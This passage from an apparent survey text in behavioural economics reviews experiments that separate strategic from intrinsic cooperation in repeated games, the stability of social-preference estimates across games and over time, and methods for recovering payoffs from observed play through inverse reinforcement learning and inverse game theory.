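The subtraction also assumes that motives are additive. A second mover who always splits the money equally returns the same amount in games A and C, so the difference is zero even if she also wants to repay the first mover. Game B still triples the money, so a first mover who sends some in that game may care about the second mover or just want to raise the total. The trust measured by subtraction combines the first mover's expectations with his willingness to take a risk. Cox acknowledges that a first mover may be counting on the second mover's altruism rather than her reciprocity.

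### Removing the next round

In a known last round, a selfish player stops cooperating, but an unselfish player may also stop if she expects her partner to. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these explanations by having players move in turn. Their 180 subjects at Tilburg University each played one supergame with δ = 0.6. Each player earned 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 33 and the other 10.

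In the main treatment, first movers chose a move for the case where the round was the last and a move for the case where it wasn't. Second movers also chose a response to each possible first move, so they answered four questions in each round. A second mover's answers therefore didn't depend on what she expected the first mover to do in that round. The table shows how often the 30 second movers in this treatment chose each strategy.

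| Strategy | Before the last round | In the last round | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative moves. It can make sense for a selfish player even though δ is slightly too low for cooperation between players who know they are both selfish. Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, reputation building is profitable if more than 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators.

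They could also break down the 32.9-percentage-point fall in cooperation in the last round. First movers who expected second movers to defect accounted for 18.6 points, second movers who had been cooperating strategically for 13.6, and second movers' reactions to the first movers' defections for only 0.8.

The experiment is good evidence that much cooperation depends on there being another round, but it does not show that reputation builders are completely selfish. In the last round, a second mover must give up 11 points to raise a cooperative first mover's payoff by 12. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she does so only if her β is at least 11/23, or 0.48. Even the strong altruists in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment put a weight of only about 0.46 on the other person's payoff when they were ahead, not counting any extra weight in response to kindness. Some reputation builders may therefore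 care about the first mover, but not enough to give up the 11 points. The experiment also cannot distinguish strong reciprocity from inequity aversion, since a player with a high β also copies the first mover in the last round.

In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) used a different game to separate intrinsic reciprocity (repaying past kindness) from instrumental reciprocity (doing favours to receive them later). In each round, a computer drew a payoff for each player. The two payoffs always added up to more than zero, but one could be negative. Both players got nothing unless both approved the draw, so a pair could earn more over time if each sometimes accepted a loss.

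The three motives imply different rules for accepting a loss. The examples below assume an altruist who values each point the other player gets half as much as one of her own, and a forward-looking player who accepts losses of up to 25 points. Each payoff pair lists the deciding player's own payoff first.

| Motive | −20, 30 | −20, 90 | −40, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
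| Instrumental reciprocity | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Intrinsic reciprocity | Depends on the partner's past sacrifices | Depends on the partner's past sacrifices | Depends on the partner's past sacrifices |

An altruist weighs her own loss against her partner's gain, while a selfish player in the equilibrium that Cabral and colleagues use as their benchmark considers only the size of her own loss. They measured a player's past kindness by adding more credit for accepting a large loss and subtracting more for refusing a small one. In two of the four treatments, they also announced the last round, when a selfish player should refuse every loss.

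They classified 74.2% of their 132 subjects as strictly selfish, 19.2% as having some concern for the other player's payoff and 3.7% as responding to kindness. In the published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) still find that selfish, forward-looking reciprocity broadly explains the sacrifices, but add that past kindness affects behaviour more subtly. This effect need not come from gratitude, because a selfish player also has reason to consider a partner's past choices. A partner who has refused even small losses is unlikely to return a favour.

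Experimenters can also hide a future round. *You always meet twice* describes a two-period trust game in which only some pairs knew that they would meet again. The others could not have been generous in the first meeting as an investment in the second. Subjects anticipated instrumental reciprocity but also rewarded intrinsic reciprocity, which supports the existence of both.

### Replacing the partner with a program

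*Facing the Grim Truth* applies the idea behind public goods games with computers to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, each played 24 supergames against a program they knew would play grim trigger. The screen showed them the program's next move before they chose their own. They had no human partner to be kind to, and the only thing they were uncertain about was when each supergame would end.

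With the payoffs in this experiment, a player earns the most points by always cooperating if δ is above 0.5 and always defecting if it is below. The students played four supergames at each of six values of δ. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response than in experiments with human partners. Uncertainty about what the other person will do is therefore probably one reason people respond less to δ in ordinary games.

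Many students still played badly. On average they cooperated in 11.5 of the 24 first rounds, although it was worth doing in only eight, and just two students made the best choice every time. Two kinds of mistake would be easy to misread in a game between people:

- **Cooperating after defecting.** Against grim trigger, this only loses points. Yet 52% of students did it at least once, and 24% in at least three of the 17 supergames that lasted more than one round. With a human partner, it could look like an attempt to make peace.
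- **Defecting after cooperating.** Some students seem to have been trying to defect in the last round, which they could not predict. Of the seven who did this most often, only one ever made the first mistake, so they probably did it on purpose. With a human partner, it could look like a loss of trust.

Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection earned more points and less often returned to cooperation after defecting. Among students with lower scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although patience should hardly matter in a game that lasts a few minutes. These patient students may have brought a habit of cooperating into the laboratory.

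Cooperation at low values of δ is hard to interpret even without a human partner, since a student could have miscalculated or followed a habit. The experiment also had no comparison group playing with human partners, so it shows that people can respond strongly to δ without any social motive, but not how much of their cooperation with other people is selfish.

### Giving the same people a dictator game

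If altruism drives cooperation in repeated games, people who give more in a dictator game should also cooperate more. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this with 278 subjects from the main treatments of the noisy prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. After the repeated games, each subject divided $6 between themselves and a participant in a later experiment.

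More generous subjects cooperated more in only one treatment, where the benefit of cooperation was so low that always defecting was the only equilibrium. In the other three, giving did not predict how often subjects cooperated or whether they were lenient. If anything, selfish subjects in these treatments were slightly less likely to always defect.

Dreber and colleagues also calculated which strategy would suit an inequity-averse player with an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. In treatments where cooperation was not an equilibrium, this player would always defect, so inequity aversion could not explain the cooperation that occurred there. In the other treatments, she would do best with an exploitative strategy that subjects rarely used. In a questionnaire, a large majority rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the partner, doing the right thing or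 not upsetting the partner.

The researchers conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to earn more. Their results better support the narrower claim that differences in altruism do not explain who cooperates when cooperation is profitable. Selfish players and altruists both have reason to cooperate in that case, so giving in a dictator game would not predict cooperation even if the altruists acted out of concern for their partners. The dictator game also does not measure reciprocity, because the recipient has done nothing for the giver to repay.

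### Asking players what they expect

Another approach removes none of the motives but measures players' beliefs, so that the researcher can check whether self-interest alone could explain their choices. Aoyagi and colleagues had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted either exactly eight rounds or a random number of rounds, with a continuation probability of δ = 7/8. In each round, subjects stated how likely they thought their co-player was to cooperate.

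The answers show that people distinguish between the two games even when they have played them the same way. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance that the co-player would cooperate in the eighth round below 60% if they knew it was the last round, but above 95% if the game might continue.

To compare beliefs with strategies, the researchers estimated which strategy each subject was playing. They then worked out what mixture of strategies each type of player must have expected, assuming that players updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Given those expectations, most types played a strategy that would earn as much as any other on the list, or nearly as much.

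In the eight-round game, subjects slightly overestimated how much others would cooperate in the last few rounds. For 80% of them, the best reply to their beliefs involved more cooperation than the best reply to others' actual play. Some of the late cooperation that looks like kindness may therefore be self-interest based on this overestimate.

But an altruist with the same expectations may choose the same strategy, and if she assumes other people are like her, her kindness may also affect what she expects them to do.

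In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) use beliefs to study how far ahead players reason about each other. In their model, a level-0 player picks a strategy at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players. The next table gives expected points in the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75 when only three strategies are available.

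| Player's strategy | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against grim trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4 | 20 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

A level-1 player thinks others are equally likely to use each of the three strategies, and always defects because this has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects others to always defect and does the same, because this earns 4 points rather than 3 or 0. Their choices are identical, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to ask what each player expects others to do.

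The experiment used the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 study. At the start of each of 25 supergames, 394 students at Purdue University chose one of ten strategies. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other players. One student chose "always defect" and expected everyone else to choose it too, which fits level 2. Another chose the same strategy but expected half of the others to play a form of tit-for-tat with two rounds of punishment, which fits neither level.

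People's answers rarely match the model exactly, so Gill and Rosokha had to decide how much error to tolerate. With too little tolerance, hardly anyone fits the model, and with too much, most people fit both levels. They chose the tolerance that placed the most students at exactly one level.

| Choice and beliefs fit | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
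| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students whose play fitted only one level, those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2. The rise in level 2 over the session is harder to interpret, because a student who has met many defectors in 24 supergames will expect defection without having to think about how others reason.

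The model also assumes that players want only points. In a wider classification that assigned the ambiguous students to one level, 36% of level-2 players in the treatment with the highest reward for cooperation chose always cooperate in the first supergame. They expected a lot of cooperation, so this choice reduced their expected points only slightly, but some of them may also have wanted their co-players to do well.

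### Does asking change how people play?

Asking people for conditional choices or beliefs may change how they think about the game. Reuben and Suetens checked this with two control treatments of 30 pairs each. In one, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, but second movers still chose a response to each possible move by the first mover. In the other, second movers played normally, seeing the first mover's choice before making their own.

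Both players cooperated in between 16% and 19% of rounds in all three treatments, and none of the differences in cooperation rates was statistically significant. The check is weakest for the most important number, the rate at which second movers cooperated in the last round after the first mover cooperated. That rate was 21% in the main treatment and 13% in normal play, but the 13% comes from only eight pairs.

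Gill and Rosokha cite a survey of experiments with other games, in which most studies found similar behaviour with conditional and ordinary choices, and none found a treatment effect with conditional choices that was absent in ordinary play. But Reuben and Suetens mention experiments in which people punished less when they made conditional choices, and in Romero and Rosokha's experiment, players cooperated less after cd rounds once their written rules were binding. Conditional choices therefore seem safer for comparing treatments than for measuring how often people punish or forgive.

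Asking people about their beliefs can affect play by prompting them to consider the other player's point of view. Aoyagi and colleagues were concerned about this, so they did not ask for beliefs from the start. Gill and Rosokha asked their first question about beliefs without warning, after students had chosen a strategy, so it could not have influenced that choice, though it could have influenced the 24 choices that followed.

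## Do estimates hold in other games and at later dates?

An estimate of α or β describes choices that a player has already made. It may also tell us about choices she has yet to make, which could mean any of three things:

- **Retest stability:** she gets about the same estimate when she plays the same game again later.
- **Individual prediction:** her estimate predicts what she does in a different game.
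- **Group prediction:** the distribution of estimates in a population predicts average play in a different game.

Estimates can predict how many people in a group will cooperate without predicting which ones. Suppose 40 out of 100 people have a β high enough to predict that they will cooperate in some game, and 40 people do cooperate. If the cooperators are 16 of the 40 people with a high β and 24 of the 60 with a low one, the predicted total is exactly right. But both groups cooperate 40% of the time, so knowing someone's β doesn't help predict her choice.

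### Four games with the same students

*A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 72 students played four games and learned the results only at the end. Eleven made choices that did not imply a unique value of α or β, which left 61.

The researchers estimated α from the lowest ultimatum offer each student would accept. For β, they used a modified dictator game with 21 choices. In each choice, the dictator could keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or take an equal split, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. A dictator who accepts the equal split at £12 each but not at £11 is indifferent at about £11.50. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β to her, and setting this equal to 11.5 gives a β of about 0.425.

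They then predicted four other decisions: the offer in the ultimatum game, the contribution to a two-person public good, and the first and second moves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each, while a player who defected on a cooperator got £17 and left the other with £7. A second mover who repays cooperation gives up £3 to avoid a lead of £10, so she should cooperate if her β is above 0.3. The threshold is the same in the public goods game, where each pound contributed cost the contributor 30p and reduced her lead by £1.

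| Predicted choice | Students predicted to make it | Students who made it | Rate among those predicted to | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half, if β is above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing, if β is below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover, if α is below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Defect on a cooperator, if β is below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 80% | 54% |

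(The figures for offers leave out two students who offered more than half. The prediction for first movers assumes that they know how β is distributed among the students.)

For offers, contributions and first moves, the predicted and actual totals do not differ significantly, but a student's parameters barely predict that student's choice. For second moves, students with a low β were more likely to defect on a cooperator, but nearly twice as many students defected as the model predicts. Reciprocity cannot explain the excess, because a second mover who wants to repay kindness would cooperate more than her β implies.

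Even the group predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't specify what the students believed about one another's preferences. If the students had known how α and β were distributed among them, the model implies that all of them should have offered half and none should have contributed to the public good, but 44 of the 61 contributed. The model matches the totals only if the students held beliefs that happen to produce them.

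Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α and β to all the games together and got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages in Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration. A researcher who saw only these group results could easily have concluded that the model worked.

In their explanation, inequity aversion stands in for different motives in different games, and a person can have one of these motives without the others. The dictator game measures concern about unequal payoffs when the recipient cannot respond. Offers and contributions may depend more on reciprocity and on what players expect from each other.

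Students who repaid cooperation as second movers also made higher offers (a correlation of 0.49), cooperated more often as first movers (0.43) and contributed more (0.41). Inequity aversion does not explain the link between the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma, but beliefs do if people who would repay cooperation expect others to repay it too.

### How measurement error weakens correlations

Low correlations can also come from noisy measurement. Suppose each measured β is a person's true β plus a random error. The reliability of the measure is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people. If the errors in two measures are independent of each other and of the true values, then

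observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

For example, suppose true values in two games each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that errors add another 1 to each variance. Each measure then has a variance of 2 and a reliability of 1/2 = 0.5. The errors are unrelated, so the covariance is still 0.8, and the observed correlation is 0.8/√(2 × 2) = 0.4, half the true correlation.

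More subjects would only give a more precise estimate of 0.4. To recover the true correlation, researchers can measure each person twice in each game. In the example, the two measurements from the same game have a correlation of 0.5, which is the reliability. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.4 by √(0.5 × 0.5) gives 0.8. Averaging each pair of measurements would raise the observed correlation only to 0.53.

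The correction depends on the errors in the duplicates being independent. If a subject misreads the instructions the same way both times, her error looks like a stable preference, and the correction is too small. If the duplicates are years apart, a real change in her preferences looks like error, and the correction is too large. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With reliabilities of 0.5, it doubles both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval.

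Blanco and colleagues' students played each game only once, so nobody can calculate how reliable the measures are. The correlation between β and contributions was 0.13, and with 61 students the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.37. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.26, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.75. So the estimates predicted individuals' behaviour poorly, but the motives behind the two choices could still be quite closely related.

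### Playing the same game again

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, used Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's method to classify the same people three times over five months by how they respond to their groupmates' contributions. The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed, at 58%, 60% and 56%, but individuals changed more. About two thirds stayed in the same category from one session to the next, and half of the 68 who completed the study were in the same category all three times. Random assignment in the same proportions would have put about 22% in the same category all three times.

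The next table shows how well different information predicted a person's category in the last session.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (call everyone a conditional cooperator) | 56% |
| Her category five months earlier | 59% |
| Her category two and a half months earlier | 69% |
| A short personality questionnaire | 66% |
| The questionnaire and her category two and a half months earlier | 71% |

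Knowing a person's category five months earlier is hardly better than having no information for predicting her current one. The questionnaire predicts it surprisingly well, mostly because agreeable people were less likely to be free riders, but Volk and colleagues had fitted the questionnaire model to the same people's earlier choices. They also point out that they measured the stability of contribution strategies, and many different preferences could produce the same strategy.

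There is little evidence over longer periods. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed earlier studies and found retest correlations for social preferences ranging from −0.15 to 0.69. The only one of these studies with more than 100 subjects followed 196 people in Vietnam for six years and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.28 in a public goods game. All these correlations may be too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

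Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Answers to survey questions about trust were fairly stable, but choices in games were not. In two villages, people played four versions of the dictator game in 2007 and again in 2009. The amounts they gave in the two years were not significantly correlated in any version, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

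Loss of income, illness and theft did not explain why people's choices changed. Many participants may have found the tasks confusing. Half had no more than five years of schooling, and in a separate question about risk, 19% in 2007 and 27% in 2009 preferred a guaranteed 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000.

### Three types in Switzerland

A much larger study found more stability, at least in the population as a whole. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, surveyed 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 467 took part in both 2017 and 2020. On each of 12 budgets, participants chose among seven ways to divide money between themselves and another person. They could pay to raise the other person's payoff on some budgets and to lower it on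 others.

The researchers grouped people with similar choices without assuming a utility function. Their algorithm starts a new group whenever someone's choices are too far from every existing group's average, so the number of groups depends on the distance allowed. Adding a third group brought people much closer to their group's average, but a fourth made little difference. The same three types appeared in all four data sets: the people surveyed only in 2017, those surveyed only in 2020, and the repeat participants in each year. The table shows the repeat participants.

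| Type | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse: pay to help people who have less and to hurt people who have more | 48% | 45% |
| Altruistic: pay to help people who have less, but not to hurt anyone | 42% | 39% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% |

The shares are similar, though the selfish group grew from 46 people to 75. Similar shares do not show that individuals kept their types, because people who join a type can replace those who leave it. Bruhin and colleagues' retest is better evidence about individuals. In it, 76% of students had the same type after three months.

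Finding the same types in four data sets does not prove that they are real, because clustering can repeatedly produce false types, as it did with Backhaus and Breitmoser's coin tosses. But these types help to predict new choices, which false types would not do. Fehr and colleagues estimated α and β from the 12 budgets and used them to predict choices on other budgets, where the same person was ahead or level under every option.

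| Method | Choices predicted exactly, range across the four data sets |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 14% |
| A machine-learning algorithm trained on the 12 budgets | 28–33% |
| One α and β for everyone | 49–65% |
| One α and β for each type | 67–73% |
| A separate α and β for each person | 68–70% |

The machine-learning algorithm reproduced at least 97% of the choices it was trained on, but unlike the utility function, it gave no basis for predicting what a person who equalises payoffs would do when no option gave equal payoffs. These predictions only concern dividing money with a passive recipient, and a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma is a harder test.

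### Comparing more games

Larger samples do show links between games. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) reports that, among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, those who cooperated more in one economic game tended to cooperate more in others. However, a single α and β may not be the best way to describe this tendency.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) describe each person with a profile, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", instead of a utility function, and ask a language model to play with that profile. For 1,734 people who had played at least five roles in a set of economic games, they left out one game, found the profile that best matched the person's choices in the others, and had the model use it to play the missing game. For almost everyone, the prediction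 compared well with that of a machine-learning model trained on how other people had played the missing game.

Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to match human behaviour closely without altruism or fairness, which were also candidates. Much of what carries over between games may therefore be how people deal with risk and what they expect of others. But Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish people's underlying motives.

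### Unstable preferences or the wrong utility function?

If a person's β does not predict her play elsewhere, the cause may be a change in her preferences, noise, or a utility function that leaves out something that matters in the other game. The table shows the correlations to expect if only one of these problems is present.

| Problem | Same game, same day | Same game, years later | Different game, same day |
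|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurement | Low | Equally low | Low |
| Changing preferences | High | Low | High |
| Wrong utility function | High | High | Low |

Blanco and colleagues' sessions lasted about 50 minutes, which leaves little time for preferences to change. Noise is not the whole explanation either. Contributions had a correlation of 0.41 with second movers' choices but only 0.13 with β. Noise in contributions would weaken both correlations, so it doesn't explain why the second is smaller. Nor was β pure noise, since it had a correlation of 0.34 with second movers' choices. With 61 students these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that contributing and repaying cooperation share a motive or a belief that the dictator game does not measure.

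The retests point more towards noise than changing preferences. Volk and colleagues cite an experiment in which 60 people played a similar public goods game five times in one session. From one game to the next, 67% stayed in the same category, almost exactly the rate that Volk and colleagues found between games played months apart. In Paraguay, answers about trust in fellow villagers were no less correlated over eight years than over five.

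Blanco and colleagues think that whether we explain inconsistent choices by unstable preferences or by several motives may be partly a matter of taste. If someone gives money away in one game and keeps it in another, we can say that her altruism is unstable, or that she has several specific motives instead of a single one called altruism. If the motives are specific, her choices should be more consistent among similar games, and Chuang and Schechter report that most studies find this. A β from a dictator game is therefore a reasonable guide to how someone will divide money in other ways, but a poor guide to whether she will contribute to a public good.

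## Can payoffs be recovered from equilibrium play?

In an experiment, the researcher sets the points and only has to estimate how players value them. A researcher who observes drivers choosing routes or firms setting prices has no payoff table to start from. Inferring a reward function from one decision-maker's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. When several players respond to each other, the problem is called inverse game theory.

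### One player and an unknown reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that could explain a player's strategy. Their observer knows the strategy and how each action changes the player's situation, or state, but not how much the player values each state. A reward function explains the strategy if the player can never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the strategy. For every state s and every other action a, the condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in lecture slides, is

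Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the strategy prescribes, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the player's expected total reward from s′ onward.

Suppose a player faces a program that plays grim trigger, with δ = 0.75. She cooperates as long as the program does, and would defect if it ever defected. When rewards depend on her move as well as the state, we can compare cooperating with defecting as in the earlier calculation. On average, cooperating earns her four rewards for mutual cooperation, while defecting earns her one for exploiting a cooperator and three for mutual defection.

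| Her rewards | Cooperating | Defecting | What she would do in a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points in the standard table | 12 | 8 | Defect |
| 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for anything else | 4 | 0 | Cooperate |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three reward functions explain her strategy. The last one would explain any strategy, because a player who values nothing can't do better by choosing differently. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed strategy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes zero rewards, but it is a rule of thumb.

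Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for imperfect choices instead. They describe each possible path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They then look for probabilities of taking each path that reproduce the average features of the observed paths. Many sets of probabilities do, so they choose the one with the most entropy, meaning that it favours some paths over others no more than the data require. The result is the logit rule applied to whole paths:

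P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Σ exp(θ · f)

where f lists the path's features, θ lists their weights in the reward function, and the sum covers all paths. Zero weights now predict that every path is equally likely, so they fit badly if people clearly prefer some paths.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They estimated the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and used them to predict the routes of the rest. On average, the predicted route covered 79% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

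The weights depend on how the researcher models mistakes. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. If drivers follow the logit rule at every junction, they take the separate route with probability one half and each of the other two with probability one quarter. A researcher who used the wrong model would wrongly conclude that drivers liked or disliked the separate route.

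Seeing the same person in different conditions also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, if players choose with this kind of noise, an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In the grim trigger example, where δ acts as the discount factor, the player who wants points would defect at δ = 0.3, while the player who values only mutual cooperation would still cooperate.

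### Whose payoffs does a mixed strategy reveal?

In a game, the best move also depends on what the other player does. Suppose Rose wants to match Colin's choice, especially if it is Left, and Colin wants to choose differently from Rose. Rose's payoff is listed first.

| | Colin chooses Left | Colin chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Rose chooses Left | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rose chooses Right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

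In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here both players have to randomise, because either could exploit a predictable opponent. Rose is willing to randomise only if both moves earn her the same on average. If Colin chooses Left with probability q, Left earns her 4q and Right earns her 1 − q, so q must be 0.2. Colin is willing to randomise only if Rose chooses Left half the time.

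Rose therefore chooses Left and Right equally often, although she gains four times as much from matching on Left. If we raise her payoff of 4 to 9, she still chooses Left half the time, but Colin's probability of choosing Left falls to 0.1. Her choices reveal his payoffs, and his choices reveal hers:

q / (1 − q) = (Rose's gain from matching on Right) / (Rose's gain from matching on Left)

This gives only a ratio. Colin's 20% is compatible with gains of 4 and 1, or 8 and 2. It is also compatible with gains of −4 and −1, because Rose would still be indifferent between her two moves, although she would then prefer not to match him.

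### Noisy choices and the missing scale

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the logit rule and correctly anticipates the other's choice probabilities. Dividing the probability of Left by the probability of Right and taking logarithms gives

ln[P(Left) / P(Right)] = λ(U_Left − U_Right)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing Left. A player's choices now depend on her own payoffs. With λ = 1, Rose chooses Left 72.2% of the time instead of 50%.

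Suppose an observer knows that λ is 1 and that Rose gets nothing when the choices differ, but not what she gets from matching. Let a be her payoff from matching on Left and d her payoff from matching on Right. Her log-odds of choosing Left are 0.95 and Colin chooses Left 39.1% of the time, so 0.391a − 0.609d = 0.95. This equation is satisfied by a = 4 and d = 1, but also by a = 2.44 and d = 0.

The observer needs a second equation. She can get one by changing Colin's payoffs and leaving Rose's alone. The second row of the table shows what happens if Colin earns 3 instead of 1 for choosing Left when Rose chooses Right.

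| Colin's payoff for Left when Rose chooses Right | Colin chooses Left | Rose chooses Left | Rose's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% | 72.2% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 46.2% | 78.8% | 1.31 |

Only a = 4 and d = 1 fit both rows. But because Colin's behaviour changed so little, the estimates are sensitive to sampling error. If Rose had happened to choose Left one percentage point more often in the second row, the estimates would be about a = 4.5 and d = 1.3.

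If the observer does not know λ, she can find only the products λa = 4 and λd = 1. A Rose with payoffs of 8 and 2 and a λ of 0.5 would behave identically in both rows. As Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) put it in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, we cannot distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. Neither more rounds nor further changes to Colin's payoffs would help.

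Virk and colleagues get round this by fixing the overall size of the payoff parameters in advance. If we require a² + d² = 1, Rose's payoffs become 0.97 and 0.24, and λ becomes 4.12. The 4 to 1 ratio comes from the data, but the value of λ depends on the chosen size. In studies of social preferences, researchers usually fix the scale by counting one of the player's own points as one unit of utility. They can then estimate both λ and the weight on the other player's points if the choices vary enough.

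### How many payoffs can the equations determine?

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the payoffs of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, can be recovered from quantal responses if λ is known. If the players have m and n possible moves, their choices give m + n − 2 log-odds equations, but the game has m × n payoffs. With 20 moves each, that is 38 equations for 400 payoffs.

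Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of a few known features. In a game between two delivery companies, for example, the features might be distance and road tolls. The observer can recover the weights if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights. This rank condition can fail even when there are more equations than weights, because some equations may repeat the information in others. If two features always rise and fall together, the observer can't separate their weights, however much play they see. When the condition fails, the method returns every combination of weights that fits the observed play.

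Virk and colleagues extended this to an unknown λ. Once they fix the size of the weights, the observer can recover the weights and λ if the rank condition holds and at least one player favours some moves over others. If both players choose completely at random, the observer cannot tell whether they are careless or have nothing to gain from choosing carefully. The estimation error falls with the square root of the number of observed rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. In simulated games with 20 moves per player and eight features, the estimated proportions between the weights stayed accurate even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten.

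These results apply to zero-sum games, which have only one quantal response equilibrium for a given λ. Other games can have several, so a data set may combine rounds from different equilibria. The average choice frequencies then need not satisfy the equations for any of those equilibria. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

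### Using regret instead of exact equilibrium

Real play may not be an equilibrium for any interesting payoffs. Suppose that in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, half of all pairs both cooperate and half both defect, and that each player's utility is her own points plus w times her co-player's. A player's regret is the utility she could have gained by replacing one move with another. As calculated earlier, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator unless w is at least 0.67. When both players defect, a player who cooperated instead would gain −1 + 4w, so she has no regret only if w is at most 0.25. No value of w meets both conditions, so this play is not an equilibrium for any w.

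Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, combined regret with the maximum-entropy principle. Among predictions under which players would have no more regret than in the observed play, whatever the value of w, their method picks the one with the most entropy. It therefore does not have to settle on one value of w. Liao and colleagues point out that the main goal is to predict behaviour. A good prediction of this kind leaves it largely unclear what players want.

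In 2015, Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers showed that a computer can efficiently find payoffs that explain an observed correlated equilibrium, as long as a small number of parameters determine the payoffs. Correlated equilibrium is broader than Nash equilibrium because it allows players' moves to depend on related signals, as drivers' moves depend on traffic lights. The search is efficient because, once the play is known, each equilibrium condition is a linear inequality in the payoffs. If the computer also has to work out the structure of the game, such as which players affect each other, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

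Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, found efficient methods for recovering payoffs from Nash equilibrium play, including in many Markov games, where players' moves also change the situation they face next. They set up the problem as a contest in which one side chooses payoffs that make the observed play look rational and the other looks for moves that would have earned more. More than one set of payoffs can still fit the same play, and setting all payoffs to zero fits any play unless the researcher restricts the candidate payoffs.

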